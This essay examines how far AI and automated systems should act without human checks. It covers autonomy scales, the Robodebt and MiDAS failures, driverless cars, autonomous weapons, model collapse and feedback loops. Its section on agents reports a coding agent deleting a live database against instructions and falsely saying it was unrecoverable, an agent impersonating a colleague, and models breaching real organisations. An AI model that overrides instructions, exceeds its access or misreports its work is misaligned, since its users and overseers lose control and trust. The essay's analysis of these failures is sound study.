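| 4. Approver | The agent, which asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential | Approve, refuse or supply a missing password |
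| 5. Observer | The agent | Read the activity log or switch the agent off |

If a user asks for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy, a level 3 agent shows its plan and revises it after the user comments. A level 4 agent shows its plan but doesn't wait for comments, and might ask only for a login and final approval of the format. A level 5 agent delivers the finished report. The same model with the same tools could work at any of these levels, so Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as the developer's choice rather than an automatic result of greater ability.

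At level 4, a person is in the loop for actions that need approval. At level 5, the person is on the loop, with a single switch that stops the agent but can't undo what it has already done. Even at level 5, the user makes the original request, so the agent hasn't chosen its own goal. The levels describe how a system is designed, not how people use it, so a level 4 agent whose user approves everything is very close to level 5 in practice.

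*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades agents by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model picks between two paths, chooses a tool and its inputs, or decides whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes new code and runs it.

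These scales can rate the same product differently. A coding agent that asks permission before every command is at the top of the second scale, because it writes and runs code, but no higher than level 4 on the first. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That is plausible if full autonomy means doing every task without oversight or control, but many agents already write and run code, which puts them at the top of the second scale. Anyone who wants to ban "fully autonomous" agents therefore has to specify which definition they are using.

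### The argument against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues (2025) make the clearest case for never building such agents. They consider how the risks to each of 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, change as people give up control. Most of their reasoning fits into the first four premises below. The fifth matters most when a government uses the system.

1. AI systems make errors that testing does not reveal.
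2. A fault in a system can affect every case it handles.
3. Systems can act faster than people can correct them.
4. Nobody can undo some of the harm.
5. The people harmed often cannot find the cause or contest it.

If all five are true of a system, one error can do a lot of damage before anyone stops it, so people should keep some control over what the system does.

Agents are particularly hard to test because they make plans that nobody specified in advance, and steps that are safe separately can be harmful together. An agent that picks one of 20 tools at each of ten steps has about ten trillion possible sequences. Even 10,000 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures in a million uses. People also make mistakes that no examination predicted, and tests of narrow systems are incomplete too. But a developer can test a narrow task, such as braking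 for an obstacle, much more thoroughly than a general assistant, so the limits of testing are a much stronger objection to letting the assistant act without a human check.

The clearest difference between a faulty program and a faulty caseworker is that a program that misreads a rule repeats the mistake for all claimants, not just one caseworker's. But a uniform fault is easier to spot than scattered human mistakes, and one correction can fix it everywhere. Agents built on language models are less uniform than fixed rules and may treat similar cases differently, which Mitchell and colleagues list as a risk. A fault in such an agent is therefore less likely to affect every case, but it is also harder to find.

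There is some direct evidence that errors go uncorrected. In the failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the fault typically occurred about 18% of the way through and became visible after another 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the mistaken belief appeared before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. One agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for a file location. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for an answer.

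These were all failed runs, so they can't show how often agents notice and correct an error in time. They also don't prove that a person has to make the correction. Wang and colleagues think an independent automatic judge that reads the unused evidence could have caught many of these errors. A spending limit or a compulsory delay can also slow an agent down, but somebody has to choose those limits, and they only work against the kinds of damage that person anticipated.

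The risk of irreversible harm supports a human check only where waiting for one is safer than acting without it. Mitchell and colleagues worry about autonomous surgeons and missile systems, where a mistake can kill. But a delay can also kill, for example when an insulin pump has to wait for approval.

People can still contest a machine's decision if they have a right to appeal to a person, and a computer can keep a better record of the reasons for a decision than an official with a heavy caseload. But an agency that automates to reduce staffing may not want to pay people to hear the appeals.

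Even with all five premises, the conclusion depends on how the risks compare with the benefits. Mitchell and colleagues say they find no clear benefit from full autonomy, but they list several benefits that can increase with autonomy, including efficiency and help for people with disabilities. They drew on research papers, marketing and news reports, and did not count harms at each level of autonomy. They acknowledge the view that highly autonomous systems might help solve problems such as climate change and hunger, and reply that even these systems should stay under some human control. Their argument seems strong enough to put the burden of proof on whoever removes the human check, but not to settle every case in advance.

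In 1980, American computers falsely indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations before staff compared different warning systems and found the mistake. The staff could do this because they had independent evidence and a few minutes to look at it.

### Robodebt

From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran a debt-recovery scheme that became known as Robodebt. It compared the income that people on benefits had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Before the scheme, a mismatch had only marked a file for manual review, and compliance officers checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year.

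Robodebt removed that officer from the start of the process and left the recipient to explain the mismatch. If she did not supply enough information, the system divided her annual income by 26 and treated the result as her income for every fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and truthfully reported no income while on benefits for the other half. The system would spread her A$20,800 across the whole year at A$800 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$800 in every fortnight she was unemployed.

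The law required the government to use what people had actually earned in each fortnight. The Federal Court of Australia, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by cutting later benefits and seizing tax refunds. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. This figure is higher possibly because some notices didn't lead to a debt based on averaging.

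The Robodebt scheme relied on long division and did not need machine learning. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme described a very rigid set of business rules that could not depart from its defined actions.

Robodebt closely fits the premise about repetition, but its error could have been detected. Lawyers at the social services department warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be lawful, but the proposal that went to the Cabinet didn't mention averaging. Once the scheme was running, tribunal members repeatedly rejected averaged debts. Each ruling helped the person who had appealed, but the department kept using the method on everyone else.

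Many people never reached that stage. The University of Technology Sydney's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* points out that the letters did not explain the basis of the debt. Recipients could therefore hardly tell whether it was wrong. The scheme ended in November 2019, the same month a class action began. It took the Royal Commission, which reported in 2023, to make public thousands of documents about who had known what.

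Officers who followed Robodebt's averaging rule would have raised the same kind of unlawful debts. But at 20,000 files a year, they would have raised far fewer than Robodebt, which reached roughly 100,000 people a year. An officer who asked an employer for payslips would also have seen that the income came from only half the year, and removing officers removed the step most likely to bring in that evidence.

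The government expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme. AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the eventual cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The 2026 settlement provides up to A$548.5 million on top of an earlier A$112 million and, for the first time, covers people who became mentally ill after a Robodebt contributed to the death of someone close to them.

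### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency opened the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to claimants in October 2013. The program looked for discrepancies between what claimants and their employers had reported. When it found one, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* that the program then followed logic trees, which led to a finding of fraud if the claimant gave certain answers or failed to reply.

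A discrepancy might be an employer's typing mistake rather than fraud, which involves an intention to deceive. A person used to look into the claim to work out which it was. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) reports that the agency later acknowledged that most cases between 2013 and 2015 had no human review. If a claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, the finding became final, and the state could take money from their wages and tax refunds. Like Robodebt, MiDAS needed no machine learning to do this, because its logic trees were rules that people had written.

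The program made over 60,000 findings of fraud, and more than 40,000 people were wrongly accused. The published error rates differ because they cover different cases. The Associated Press (2017) reported a 93% error rate in a review of cases the computer had decided. A few months later, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reported that the agency was reviewing about 28,000 more and had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year.

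According to figures IEEE Spectrum published in 2018, after the agency had finished, about 85% of the 40,195 fully automated findings were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 in which a person had some involvement. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap may not be due to human involvement. Still, wrongly accusing people 44% of the time is terrible, and that figure should have alarmed anyone who wanted to fix MiDAS just by putting a person back into it.

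People outside the agency and lower-level staff noticed the problem first. Michigan Public (2015) reported in July that an advocate for claimants had seen fraud cases surge when the new system arrived and was calling it "robo-fraud". Around August, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, the agency's director switched off automatic fraud decisions because staff had told her the system was finding fraud too often. By then the system had been running for about 22 months. In November, the federal Department of Labor formally found that the practice had broken federal rules.

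A lawyer who led the agency's policy unit testified that he had earlier recommended against the decision trees and that nobody acted on his advice. The problem may have been less obvious because the fund that received penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year. The state would probably have worried much sooner if the system had wrongly paid people.

Claimants could formally object by asking the agency to reconsider, going before an administrative judge, asking that judge for a rehearing, appealing to a commission and then going to court. But anyone who missed the questionnaire and the 30-day deadline could learn of the finding against them from a missing tax refund. The collections department told callers who asked about a finding to hang up and call another number, and the head of the department had no power to stop collection.

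Court rulings on the agency's responsibility were mixed. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit let a lawsuit proceed because every reasonable employee should have known that the state must give people adequate notice before penalising them, the Associated Press reported in *State loses key ruling in lawsuit over bogus jobless fraud* (2019). The same court later gave two supervisors immunity because the four remaining claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money, and no earlier case clearly established that this was too little.

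### Agents that went further than intended

Unlike Robodebt and MiDAS, which followed their instructions, AI agents can depart from theirs. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told it to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. He discovered this quickly because he was working with the agent at the time. He then restored the data himself, although the agent had wrongly reported that they could not be recovered.

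Lemkin thought his instruction put him in the loop, but the agent was still technically able to delete the data without his approval. Replit responded by separating live databases from development databases, which protects the live data even if an agent ignores the user's instructions.

Restoring a backup copy can't undo the disclosure of confidential files, and neither can closing the gap that allowed it. In June 2026, for example, an AI agent gained access to non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal.

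The following month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The earliest incident was in April, about three months before the disclosure, and a harmful software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems. Feng and colleagues suggest that developers might be justified in building level 5 agents for a closed environment, where the agents' actions can't affect the outside world. The breaches complicate this, one of the better arguments for such agents, because they show that somebody independent of the agent has to check that the environment really is closed.

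The time to discovery in these three incidents ranged from almost immediately to months, and the user's presence probably explains much of the difference. Lemkin was watching his own project, while the owners of the three organisations had no reason to be watching somebody else's test. The incidents can't be used to estimate how often agents cause damage, because nobody knows how many similar runs ended harmlessly.

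### When a human check is too slow

A driver may need a second and a half to react, and in that time a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 42 metres. Automatic emergency braking can start much sooner. Research by America's Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that cars with both automatic braking and a collision warning had about half as many rear-end crashes. Most of that benefit would disappear if the driver had to approve the braking first.

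Human intervention can also make things worse. In 2002, two aircraft were on course to collide over Überlingen in southern Germany. The automatic warning system told one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller, who didn't know this, told the first crew to descend. They followed his instruction while the other crew followed the system's, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people. The system isn't fully autonomous, because pilots still fly the aircraft when it gives a warning, but the accident is a strong argument against letting a person with less information overrule an automatic system at the last moment.

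Driverless cars are a larger test because they handle whole journeys. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, published a comparison covering 56.7 million miles without a driver. The cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers in the same areas, and 85% fewer that caused a suspected serious injury. Waymo employs the researchers and chooses where its cars operate, though the researchers tried to adjust for location. The estimate for serious injuries is also quite uncertain because such crashes are rare. At the American average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused fewer than one death over that distance, so the comparison can't establish whether Waymo's cars prevent deaths.

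The same fleet also had a repeated fault. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times, including several times after an update meant to prevent it. Waymo recalled the software on about 3,000 cars that December. A company can update software on that many cars much faster than it can retrain that many human drivers, which supports the claim that uniform faults are easier to fix. But Waymo needed outsiders with cameras on their buses to show that its earlier fix hadn't worked.

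People still oversee Waymo's cars, though nobody approves each turn of the wheel. Waymo decides where the cars may go, its remote staff answer the cars' requests for guidance, and regulators can take away its permission to operate. The evidence supports removing that turn-by-turn check for a company that measures crashes and can quickly withdraw its cars, but it doesn't justify the same freedom for an agent whose mistakes nobody counts.

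### Autonomous weapons

Weapons are the hardest case because the arguments for and against requiring human approval are both unusually strong. A ship may have seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, and waiting for approval could kill the crew. But a weapon that selects its own targets has to work against an enemy who is trying to confuse it. Many copies could also make the same mistake at once, and no later appeal can reverse the deaths.

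A human operator with only seconds to decide is a weak safeguard. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The system had classified the British plane as an incoming missile. The crew could in principle have held fire, but they had very little time and almost nothing to check the classification against.

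American policy does not require a person to approve each target. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might exercise that judgment by deciding when and where to activate the weapon, without choosing what it hits. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden or very large attacks.

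This flexibility makes sense for missile defence, where targets have a recognisable speed and path and waiting is obviously dangerous. It is much harder to defend for a weapon that searches a town for people. Whether someone is a fighter, a civilian or trying to surrender can depend on details that no test covered. A supporter could reply that soldiers also kill civilians through fear, anger or exhaustion, and that a machine might eventually kill them less often. Even if that were true, many people would still object to a death that no person had decided on, for the same reason that some want a human judge even when a machine is more accurate.

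Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Under the main proposal, states would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use in accordance with the laws of war, and restrict the rest, for example by limiting their targets, the area they cover or how long they operate. Those limits would keep people over the loop even where nobody could intervene in a particular attack.

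In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks on autonomous weapons, and the Secretary-General has called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The United States and Russia voted against another resolution in committee in November 2025. The expert group drafting the text is due to report to a review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement that nearly all the others support.

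## What happens when models learn from the outputs of models

If an autonomous pipeline uses a model's outputs as training data, an uncaught error can affect the next model as well as the person whose case the model handled. Model collapse is the loss of accuracy and variety in models trained repeatedly on the outputs of earlier models. Researchers disagree about how likely it is outside the laboratory, but the mechanism is simple enough to work out by hand.

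### A copy of a copy

Suppose the housing-benefit agency can't publish its claims for privacy reasons. It fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) to the rents in 100 real claims, draws 100 artificial rents from the curve and publishes those. Someone else fits a new curve to the artificial rents and draws another 100, and so on.

Fitting the curve means estimating the average rent and the variance, which measures how widely rents spread around the average. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance between the n rents and their own mean. It tends to come out slightly low, because a sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one. The expected estimate is 1 − 1/n times the variance of the curve that produced the rents, so after t rounds:

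expected variance = (1 − 1/n)ᵗ × original variance

With 100 rents per round, the curve loses 1% of its variance each time on average, and about 37% remains after 100 rounds.

Statisticians often correct for this by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. This keeps the expected variance the same, but collapse still happens. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and a 20% rise followed by a 20% fall leaves only 96%. After 100 rounds, a typical sequence of curves has about 36% of its original variance. The average stays at 100% only because a few sequences have far more than the original. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), the founding paper on the subject, proved that the variance goes to zero with probability 1 even with the corrected estimate. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*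 (2025) points out that developers of language models train only one sequence, so an average over many is a poor guide to what will happen to theirs.

Larger samples slow the loss. If the sample starts at 100 and doubles every round, about 98% of the expected variance remains no matter how long the process runs, even without the correction. *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis by Ott (2025), shows for simple models that collapse occurs unless the amount of data grows fast enough or the old data stay in the training set.

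### Why rare cases vanish first

When the variance has fallen to 37% of its original value, rents near the average look much as they did before. If the average hasn't moved, the share of rents within one original standard deviation of it rises from 68% to 90%. But the share more than three original standard deviations away drops from 1 in 370 to about 1 in 1.4 million. A test on ordinary claims would probably miss this loss of extreme rents.

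Categories can disappear altogether. Suppose the agency publishes 1,000 artificial claims, and one real claim in 1,000 is for a houseboat mooring. The artificial set has a 37% chance of containing no houseboat claims. A type of tenancy that makes up 1% of claims has only a 0.004% chance of being left out. If houseboats are missing and each later model just reproduces the proportions in the previous model's output, none of those models will generate a houseboat claim.

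Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases early model collapse. In late collapse, the model's output barely resembles the original data and often has very little variety. If successive models keep learning from the artificial claims, every claim will eventually be of the same type. Biologists call this process genetic drift.

Total collapse takes much longer than the loss of rare examples, such as houseboats. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, calculate that the expected number of rounds before total collapse is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the original data, a measure of its variety. Taken literally, this means that people could train trillions of language models on the public internet before noticing the start of total collapse.

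### From bell curves to language models

Real models also introduce errors unrelated to sample size. A model may be too simple for the data, as when someone fits one bell curve to rents that cluster around two values, or the training method may favor some patterns over others. Shumailov and colleagues therefore tested a small language model, Meta's OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles.

Training on real articles cut the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The model then wrote a continuation for every short block of text, and the next model trained on the resulting artificial collection, which was as large as the original. Later models did noticeably worse when no real text was kept, but the damage was minor when each round included a random 10% of the real text.

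Later models wrote more of the text that the first model was likely to write, along with some that it would never have written. When asked to continue a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about cathedrals, while the fifth generation wrote about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages.

But performance did not keep getting worse indefinitely. Schaeffer and colleagues report that in an earlier version of the paper, perplexity rose at first and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Some of the narrowing may also have come from beam search, the method the models used to generate text. It looks for highly likely continuations, so it can leave out rare text however large the sample is.

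### Keeping the real data

In most of the early experiments, each new data set replaced the old one. In practice, old data remain available after a model is trained, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the data with accumulating them in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. They trained small language models on children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data in this test came from models. Test error rose round after round when each model's stories replaced the previous ones, but it stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

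The same paper explains the difference with linear regression, which fits a straight-line formula to data, such as a rent predicted from floor area. Every round of generated data adds fresh random error. If the data are replaced, each new error counts in full, so after t rounds the expected test error is t times the first model's. If the data accumulate, round i supplies only 1/i of the training set, and because the test squares its errors, round i adds only 1/i² as much. The total is:

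1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. In *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), Apratim Dey and David Donoho extended the result to a wider family of statistical models.

The amount of data can't explain the whole difference. If each round's generated data replace the old data, and each new dataset is larger than the last by a fixed amount, the error still rises without limit, though slowly. The table gives the expected error as a multiple of the first model's.

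| Rounds | Replace, same amount | Replace, growing amount | Accumulate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

In a test of accumulation on photographs of faces, error still rose slowly, and the generated faces kept broad features such as gender but lost details such as glasses. Rare features can therefore fade even when the developer keeps every real photograph.

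A limit on the error also doesn't mean that the generated data helped. After 100 rounds of accumulation, the model has 100 times as much data as the first model and 63% more error. With the same amount of real data, its error would have been less than 1% of the first model's.

### A dispute about what counts as collapse

Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues are more pessimistic. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), they argue that mixing in real data generally does not prevent collapse unless the synthetic share of the training set shrinks towards zero. Reweighting the data doesn't prevent it either, unless the weights remove nearly all the synthetic data.

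Even a small share of generated data can limit how accurate an estimate gets, however much data is collected. Suppose the agency estimates the average rent from 99 real claims for every generated one, and the generated rents are $100 too high. Adding more claims in the same proportion shrinks the random error, but the estimate stays $1 too high. If 30% of the claims were generated, it would stay $30 too high. Whether the limit matters therefore depends on the share of generated data and on how wrong those data are.

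Dohmatob and colleagues also predict that larger models degrade more when synthetic data differ a lot from real data, although this can reverse once a model is large enough to fit its training data exactly. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) uses an even stricter standard and finds that the amount of synthetic data must be exponentially smaller than that of real data to guarantee that a model's distribution stays close to the original.

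These results are compatible with those of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who call it collapse only if error grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Under some, any increase in error is collapse, while others require rare data to disappear or invented data to appear. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it reported collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited their chart as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse.

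Schaeffer is also an author of the accumulation paper, so it is unsurprising that *Position* describes accumulation as the more realistic setting. Still, the alternative assumption, that developers discard all their real data, is hard to defend. *Position* forecasts that the error of leading models will not grow catastrophically, but that the models will lose some rare data and minority groups will often bear more of the harm. This forecast seems about right, since rare cases faded even in the experiment with accumulated photographs.

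*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) repeats the claim that recovery is nearly impossible once a model has collapsed. That may be true for a developer who has only the collapsed model, but one who kept the original data can train another model.

When models learn from each other, keeping real data in one place may not be enough to prevent collapse. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent models as points in a diagram, with an arrow wherever one learns from another. In their example, a model that learns only from itself collapses, and so does a second model that learns from both the first and a stable source. Collapse depends on whether any of a model's sources lacks its own connection to stable data, which a developer who downloads text from thousands of websites will find hard to check.

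### What developers do with generated data

Developers train capable models partly on generated text, which suggests that synthetic data do not always ruin a model. Microsoft, for example, trained its Phi models on artificial textbooks. It reported better reasoning but acknowledged a greater risk of invented facts.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest controlled comparison, with over 1,000 language models trained on web text, web text rephrased by another model, generated textbooks, or mixtures. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same test error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Training only on rephrased text had no such advantage. Models trained only on generated textbooks did notably worse, and some of the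 textbook mixtures showed the pattern that collapse theory predicts.

Rephrased text probably does less harm because its facts still come from a web page, whereas a generated textbook starts from a few keywords and the model has to supply the rest. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of rephrasing, since the ordinary web text was unfiltered and part of the benefit could come from cleaning it up. The study covered only one round of training, so it can't show what would happen if the resulting models wrote the training data for the next ones.

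Some developers design repeated training to avoid the conditions that cause collapse. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a system that generates a large pool of questions each round, selects some and has a stronger labeller answer them. The system then retrains the original base model on all the data verified so far. The labeller adds information that the model being trained doesn't have.

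### Generate, verify, retrain

A verifier is a person or program that accepts or rejects generated data before training. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked out what happens when a verifier checks every round but is itself slightly wrong. Their mathematics uses linear regression, so rents and floor areas can illustrate it:

1. The agency fits a model to a few real claims. The true rent is $20 per square metre, but the model estimates $17.
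2. The model generates data. It gives each of many imaginary flats a rent of $17 per square metre, plus or minus some random variation.
3. The verifier expects a different rent, say $21 per square metre, and accepts any flat whose rent is close enough to that. It answers only yes or no.
4. The agency fits a new model to the accepted flats. The verifier rejected more of the low rents than the high ones, so the new estimate is above $17.
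5. The agency repeats the process from step 2 with the new model, generating more flats each time.

Suppose each round closes 30% of the gap between the model's estimate and the verifier's figure. The 30% is invented, and the real rate would vary. The table shows the model's estimate with three verifiers.

| Round | Verifier expects $20 (correct) | Verifier expects $21 | Verifier expects $25 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
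| 0 | $17.00 | $17.00 | $17.00 |
| 1 | $17.90 | $18.20 | $19.40 |
| 2 | $18.53 | $19.04 | $21.08 |
| 4 | $19.28 | $20.04 | $23.08 |
| 10 | $19.92 | $20.89 | $24.77 |

The worst verifier gives the best result after one round because it moves the model fastest in a direction that happens to be right. By round 10, the model is further from the truth than it was at the start, so a team that tested only the first round would choose the wrong verifier.

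Yi and colleagues split the error after one round of training into three parts. The first comes from randomness in the generated data and shrinks as the verifier accepts more examples. The second comes from chance variation in the small original sample. Filtering reduces this part too, because the verifier tends to reject data that reflect an estimate thrown off by that variation. The third is the verifier's own bias, which filtering adds. The round improves the model if the reduction in random error outweighs the added bias.

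Over many rounds, the influence of the original real data fades. Yi and colleagues prove that, if the amount of accepted data keeps growing, the model converges to the verifier's "knowledge center", which is the $20, $21 or $25 in the example. A stricter verifier gets it there faster but doesn't change where it ends up. Without a verifier, the model doesn't move toward any particular value. More generated data can then stop random errors from building up, but can't correct the original $17.

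### Five hundred digits and forty rounds

Yi and colleagues tested this on MNIST's handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on only 500 real images. A second program, trained to tell real digits from generated ones, scored the generator's output. The 10% it rated most real for each digit became the next training set.

Fréchet inception distance measures the quality of generated images by comparing their statistics with those of real images, and lower scores are better. After 40 rounds, the best generator scored 21.17, not far from the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the verifier, the images got much worse.

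The strong verifier had learned from all 60,000 real images, and its yes-or-no answers gave the generator information about them. The result therefore doesn't show that 500 images and a filter can nearly replace 60,000. Generators with verifiers trained on fewer real images stopped improving early or got worse.

In the language test, a small model called SmolLM2 wrote summaries of news articles. Each round, the researchers kept the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with summaries written by people, and trained the model on those. Its scores improved for several rounds and then levelled off. Without this filtering, the scores fluctuated around the starting point over the 15 rounds but did not collapse.

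The verifier in this test had the human summaries to compare against, so it was more like an answer key than a fallible reviewer. The test shows that selection can help a language model, but not what happens when the verifier is biased, which is the more worrying part of the theory.

### What a verifier passes on

A verifier, whether a person or a better model, can prevent decay, but the model can also learn the verifier's mistakes. If caseworkers judge generated claims by whether they look typical, later models will learn the caseworkers' idea of a typical claim. Caseworkers who check the claims against real tenancy records are more likely to make later models accurate.

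The housing-benefit agency's reviewers would do more good as verifiers of training data than they do by overturning decisions. Of the 9,430 decisions they let stand, only 120 are wrong. If the agency trained its next model on those 9,430 alone, the error rate in the data would fall from 2% to about 1.3%. The 490 correct decisions the reviewers object to would simply be missing from the training set, whereas overturning them harms claimants.

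Those false alarms are harmless only if they are spread evenly across types of claim. Suppose unusual tenancies make up 1% of claims, and reviewers reject half of them because they look odd but only 5% of the rest. If each new model generates claims in the same proportions as its training data, unusual tenancies will make up about 0.04% after five rounds. Unlike the loss of houseboats by chance, this decline happens however large the sample is.

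Some traits can get past a verifier. Xie and Hu describe experiments on subliminal learning in which a model with a preference for owls generated data unrelated to owls. A second model trained on that data acquired the preference, even after researchers had filtered the data. The effect did not appear when the two models came from different base models. Developers can therefore lower this risk by generating data with a model that has a different base, which is probably more reliable than asking reviewers to look for a trait that isn't visible in the data.

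### How strict a verifier should be

*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) also uses linear regression, but its verifier compares each generated answer with the exact one and accepts those within a chosen margin. Because this verifier has no bias, Sheen and Zhou can study how strict it should be and how varied the generated answers should be.

Suppose the true rent of a flat is $2,000, the model's estimate is $1,700, and the verifier accepts answers within $100 of the truth. If the model's answers vary with a standard deviation of $50, only about 3 in 100,000 will pass. With a standard deviation of $300, about 16% will pass, and the model can learn from them. With a standard deviation of $3,000, fewer than 3% will pass. Sheen and Zhou find that a moderate amount of random variation gives the best results for a similar reason. If the model's answers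 hardly vary, the verifier mostly accepts examples that the model already gets right.

A stricter margin makes the accepted answers more accurate but leaves fewer of them, so it isn't always better. When developers retrain only some of a model's internal values, a common way to save money, tightening the margin at first reduces the error and then increases it. Errors in the values they don't retrain also continue to affect the result. When they retrain all the values and the margin is small compared with the random variation, the original error shrinks by a roughly constant proportion each round.

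Yi and colleagues explain where repeated checking leads when the verifier is biased, while Sheen and Zhou explain how much can go wrong even with an unbiased verifier. Both assume that a single correct formula exists. Language may have no such formula, as Yi and colleagues acknowledge, because a good summary can be short or detailed. If a verifier always prefers the short one, that preference can't be measured as a distance from the truth.

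Both also keep the verifier fixed, whereas human verifiers get tired, change their standards, and may ask a chatbot for help, as some annotators already do. If caseworkers increasingly rely on the agency's model to judge what a normal rent is, their $21 will drift towards its $17, and the model will learn less from their approval.

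## When a system's decisions become its own evidence

A model can distort its training data even when it generates none of it. The crime records that a police force uses to retrain its prediction software describe real events, unlike the generated data behind model collapse. But if the force used earlier predictions to decide where officers would be present to record crimes, the records partly reflect those predictions.

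### Patrols and crime records

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) separates the crimes that residents report from those that officers discover on patrol. Discovered crimes create the feedback loop, because officers can discover them only where the software has sent patrols, and those crimes then enter the records it uses to suggest the next patrols.

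They model this with an urn that holds one ball for every recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Each day works as follows:

1. Somebody draws a ball at random and the only officer patrols the district of that colour.
2. The ball goes back into the urn.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in. Suppose that the chance of this is the same in both districts.

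Suppose A starts with six records and B with four, purely by luck. The officer has a 60% chance of going to A. If he finds a crime there, the chance rises to 7/11, or 64%, and a second find in A raises it to 67%. If he finds the first crime in B instead, A's chance falls to 55%. These changes cancel out on average, so A's expected share stays at 60% and doesn't move towards the correct 50%. Each new record also matters less than the one before. After 1,000 records, one more changes the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the allocation has more or less settled at the level set by the early finds.

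A's final share of the patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts, here 6 and 4. A ends up with more than half of the patrols about 75% of the time and more than 70% of them about 27% of the time. Its share ends up between 45% and 55% about 20% of the time.

A longer history makes this worse. If the districts start with 600 and 400 records, A's share will nearly always settle between 57% and 63%. The 1,000 records make the original imbalance almost impossible to shift, yet a police chief might trust the allocation more because of them.

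If crime rates differ even slightly, with say a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and 11% in B, all patrols in the model eventually go to B. This can take a very long time. If each district starts with 100 records, then, ignoring luck, B needs about 205,000 records before it has twice as many as A. For two nearly equal districts, the starting records probably matter much more in practice than the eventual shift to one district.

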